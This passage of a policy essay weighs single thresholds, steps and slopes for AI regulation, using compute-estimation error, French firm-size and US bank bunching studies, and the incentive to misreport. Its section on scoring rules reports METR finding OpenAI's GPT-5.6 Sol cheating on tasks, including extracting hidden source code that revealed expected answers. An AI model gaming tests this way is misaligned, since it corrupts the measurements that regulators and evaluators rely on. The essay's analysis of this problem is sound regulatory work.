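Suppose a developer trained a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 10 percent below the EU's threshold, and a regulator has to estimate that figure from outside the company. Assume the estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, between 0.45 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 95 percent of the time. Assume also that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equally large errors, and that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely.

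On that scale, a factor of two is a distance of 0.301. A bell curve has 95 percent of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation is 0.301 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.154. The threshold is 0.046, or about 0.3 standard deviations, above the model's true value. About 38 percent of the curve is above the threshold, so the regulator would wrongly place the model there about 38 percent of the time, and its developer would then owe all the extra duties instead of none.

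Suppose the duties rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, from nothing at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to their full amount at about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer should then owe about 45 percent of the full amount. Two-thirds of the time, the error changes this share by no more than 15 percentage points. An estimate of twice the true compute raises it only to about 75 percent.

The table adds a staircase with four equal steps across the same range.

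| Rule | How often the error changes the duty | Average error, as a share of the full duty |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 38% of the time | 38% |
| Four steps | 44% of the time | 11% |
| Slope | Almost always | 12% |

These results depend on the model being so close to 10^25. A single threshold misclassifies a model at 2 × 10^25 only 2.5 percent of the time, while the slope is still off by about 12 percent on average.

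The slope doesn't reduce the total error across all models. Suppose that models are spread evenly along the logarithmic scale and that the regulator overestimates each by a tenth of an order of magnitude. Under the single threshold, models within that distance below the line wrongly get the full duty. Under the slope, ten times as many models each get a tenth of the full duty too much. The total excess is the same, as it would be for a staircase.

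The case for the slope is that one large error usually does more damage than several small ones. In the earlier example of a developer with $10 million of expected harm, the first $1 million of safeguards prevented $5 million of harm, the second $2.5 million and the third $1.25 million. If a mistake excuses one developer from all $3 million of safeguards, society suffers $8.75 million more harm and saves $3 million, a net loss of $5.75 million. If mistakes excuse three such developers from only the third million, society suffers $3.75 million more harm and saves $3 million, a net loss of $0.75 million. This favours slopes and small steps for duties that can vary in amount.

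### What the developer knows

Developers know their own compute much better than outsiders do. If the developer in the example could count its operations to within 5 percent, it would almost never mistake 0.9 × 10^25 for a figure above the threshold. The 38 percent applies to a regulator who can't see the developer's records.

Such a regulator would also struggle to catch a false report. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 0.9 × 10^25, an outside estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 would be consistent with both figures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, which would make false reports easier to catch.

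A developer can know exactly how much compute it used to train a model and still be unsure how much of it counts toward a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the initial training run took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and later training makes up 15 percent of the total, which is in the middle of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite. The model is below the threshold if the law counts only the initial run, but above it if the law counts all training, which comes to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

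Rough estimates are still good enough to decide whose records to inspect. If the regulator asked for records whenever an outside estimate exceeded 0.5 × 10^25, it would miss only 2.5 percent of models whose true compute was 10^25. It would inspect the records of quite a few exempt models, but handing over records is far less burdensome than carrying out the full set of duties.

### When the scoring rule decides the score

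Capability is harder to measure than compute. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

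The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. The table shows where each result would fall in a hypothetical set of tiers with thresholds at 8, 40 and 160 hours, roughly a working day, week and month. The last column shows how many days of outside testing would be required if the requirement rose continuously from 0 days at 1 hour to 40 days at 1,000 hours, again on a logarithmic scale.

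| If cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Place on the ladder | Testing on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | First step | 14 days |
| No result, so METR discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Second step | 25 days |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Third step | At least 32 days |

The model falls on a different step under each of the three ways of scoring the same test. The slope doesn't solve the problem, because the required testing more than doubles between the first and last rows of the table. The confidence intervals add further doubt, and the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

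More testing could narrow those intervals, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether cheating counts. METR's usual rule is sensible for measuring what a model can do within the rules. In a law, it could put a model in a lower tier because the model cheated, even though cheating is one of the things regulators worry about.

The scoring rule also affects how models compare. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An audit requirement based on a developer's distance from the leaders would therefore also depend on the scoring rule.

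The three estimates fall on different sides of a single threshold at 40 hours but on the same side of one at eight hours, though the first interval extends below eight. This kind of uncertainty is less likely to change a classification when the classes are wide, provided that the boundary between them is well away from the disputed values.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. Experts may be able to answer a yes-or-no question about a model even when they can't give it a reliable score. But METR's judgement relied partly on OpenAI's information, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

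### Why firms stop just short of a jump

Honest errors can raise or lower a developer's score, but avoidance always lowers it. Avoidance is tempting near a threshold where obligations jump, because a firm close to its most profitable size loses very little profit by being slightly smaller.

Suppose duties costing $2.5 million a year begin when a developer's revenue passes $500 million. Holding revenue $1 million below its most profitable level costs the developer $4,000 in profit, and the loss grows with the square of the cut. A $10 million cut therefore costs $400,000, and a $25 million cut costs $2.5 million.

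A developer that would otherwise earn $510 million in revenue gives up $400,000 of profit by stopping at the $500 million threshold but saves $2.5 million by avoiding the duties, so it stops. One that would earn $530 million would give up $3.6 million by stopping, so it crosses the threshold and accepts the duties. Every developer that would have earned between $500 million and $525 million ends up at the threshold, leaving none just above it.

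A change of slope could replace the jump. The cost of the duties would start at zero at $500 million of revenue and rise by $10,000 for each further $1 million, until it reached $2.5 million at $750 million. For the developer at $510 million, cutting revenue by $1 million would lose $4,000 of profit and save $10,000 in duties. Cutting a second $1 million would lose another $12,000 and still save only $10,000. The developer would do best to cut about $1.25 million, which would leave it well above the threshold. Only developers that would otherwise have earned between $500 million and $501.25 million would stop at $500 million.

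The developer at $700 million also cuts about $1.25 million, because it faces the same rate. If revenues were evenly distributed, developers would give up almost the same total revenue as under the jump but lose only about a thirteenth as much profit, because many small cuts cost much less than a few big ones.

### French firms at 50 employees

French firms cluster at 49 employees because a firm that reaches 50 must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff, among other duties.

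*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the sizes of French firms between 1995 and 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as size increases. France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer from 50 to about 59. Beyond that, the regular pattern resumed at a lower level. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly 49 for two years running, compared with 4 percent of firms at 47.

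Garicano and colleagues concluded that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Hiring the 50th employee added regulatory costs of only about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay. Most of the burden on larger firms came from costs that rose with each additional employee. The researchers estimated the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

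These results assume that firms recorded at 49 employees really had 49. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that many did not. The spike at 49 appears in the number of employees that firms declare on their tax returns, which has no effect on their taxes and carries no tax penalty if wrong. The spike disappeared when Askenazy and colleagues counted employees from payroll records using the same definition.

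The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, which is hard to explain as careless counting. Underreporting also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. Few outsiders could see a firm's legal headcount, so whether anyone demanded a works council often depended on the declared number. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 percent to 60 percent once declared size passed 49.

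Garicano and colleagues had also found a less distinct jump in payroll data. They argued that their cost estimate still held because it depended mainly on the lower number of larger firms, and that some payroll measures left out many short-term jobs. The size of the economic loss therefore remains in dispute, but the evidence of misreporting is strong.

A regulator should care whether firms avoid a threshold by staying below it or by misreporting. A firm that stays at 49 employees really is smaller, whereas a firm that has 55 and declares 49 avoids the duties without changing anything else. Similarly, a developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 0.9 × 10^25 has the same model, with fewer safeguards than if it had reported accurately.

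### American banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US banking law, added duties for banks at $10 billion in assets and more at $50 billion. Banks above $10 billion had to run yearly stress tests, set up risk committees, and accept a cap on the debit card fees they charged shops.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses quarterly reports from American banks between 2001 and 2019. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 1.09 banks with $10–11 billion in assets for every bank with $9–10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42. Banks did not cluster in the same way just below $20 billion or $40 billion, so they were not simply stopping at round numbers.

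Alvero and colleagues used the size of the clusters to estimate that the duties at $10 billion in assets cost a bank about 0.41 percent of its yearly profits, and those at $50 billion a further 0.11 percent. That comes to about $4.2 million a year for a bank with $50 billion in assets. The banks' own estimates were much higher, at 9.9 percent of profits in one industry survey.

In the model, even a small jump in costs can strongly affect behaviour. A bank that would otherwise have grown to about $11 billion in assets stopped at $10 billion, giving up roughly 9 percent of the assets it would have had to avoid a cost of 0.41 percent of its profits. Stopping was worthwhile because the last assets a bank adds earn little more than they cost to fund. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half, and the estimated cost at $50 billion almost disappeared.

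The four bank categories introduced in 2019, which had left Silicon Valley Bank under lighter rules, replaced one size threshold with several. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares bank sizes before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. After the change, the cluster of banks below $50 billion shrank, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. A new cluster appeared below $100 billion, and a weaker one appeared below $250 billion.

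The Cleveland Fed suggests that the second cluster is fainter because crossing $250 billion mostly tightens requirements a bank already has, while crossing $100 billion brings new kinds of requirements. That fits the theory that smaller jumps cause less bunching. But only five banks grew past $100 billion after the change and four past $250 billion, and pandemic deposits and inflation were making banks larger at the time. Lawmakers had also raised the entry threshold, so the effect of adding steps can't be cleanly separated from the effect of that increase.

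### Whether AI developers avoid thresholds

It would be hard to tell from the available numbers whether AI developers bunch below thresholds. Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks, while CSIS counted about 18 AI models above 10^25 FLOP. Regulators could find clustering among just eight American G-SIBs because they had each bank's score, but compute figures for AI models are often estimates by outsiders. If those estimates were off by a factor of two, a cluster of models at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would appear scattered on both sides of the line. When Garicano and colleagues increased the measurement error in a simulation, the French cluster became almost impossible to see.

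*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on published work describing how developers could build highly capable models while staying below a training-compute threshold. That work shows that avoidance is possible, but not that any developer has done it to escape a law.

Avoidance is most likely among developers behind the frontier who plan to use slightly more compute than the threshold. Compute affects capability mainly when it increases several times over, so a developer planning to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut that to 0.99 × 10^25 and lose very little capability. The cut would hardly make the model safer, but it would remove all the extra duties. A leading developer at ten times the threshold would have to give up far too much capability to get below it.

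Developers might also avoid a revenue threshold by timing their sales. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer heading for $502 million might be able to put off a $3 million sale from December to January. That would delay its entry into the upper class by a year without making its model any less dangerous.

### More steps or a slope

Adding tiers reduces what a firm gains by staying below any one threshold, but it gives more firms a threshold to dispute. ABA Banking Journal reported that two banking associations have asked US regulators to raise the thresholds for bank categories in line with growth and inflation since 2019. They also want the thresholds indexed in future and the number of categories reconsidered. Risk.net's analysis *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* found that adjusting the thresholds for economic growth could lower requirements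 for six large banks. Regulators must also justify each threshold, and the Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* acknowledges that choosing one can be subjective.

More thresholds can also make avoidance harder to see. Garicano and colleagues note that Portugal has several size thresholds and no clear cluster of firms like the French one, although regulation seems to slow firms' growth there too.

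A slope leaves no boundary to dispute, but it gives every firm some reason to lower its score. Under the original slope, each point on the 100-point indicator adds 0.4 days of outside testing. If a day costs $50,000, a developer at 80 that reports 75 saves $100,000. Under a single threshold at 50, that developer would save nothing by reporting 75, while a developer at 51 that reported 49 would save 40 days of testing, or $2 million.

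Small lies are easier to deter on the slope than at the single threshold. If a regulator catches one false report in four, a fine of more than $400,000 removes the gain from the five-point lie on the slope. At the single threshold, the fine would have to exceed $8 million, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer on the slope could tell a bigger lie, but auditors would be more likely to notice it.

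Fines work less well when the indicator is a capability score. A developer can get a low score without lying, by giving its testers less time or hiring less skilled ones, and it is difficult to prove that the testers should have found more. If obligations rise continuously with the score, even the developer with the most dangerous model would save money by testing it less thoroughly, whereas a single threshold gives no such incentive to a developer that is certain to be above it.
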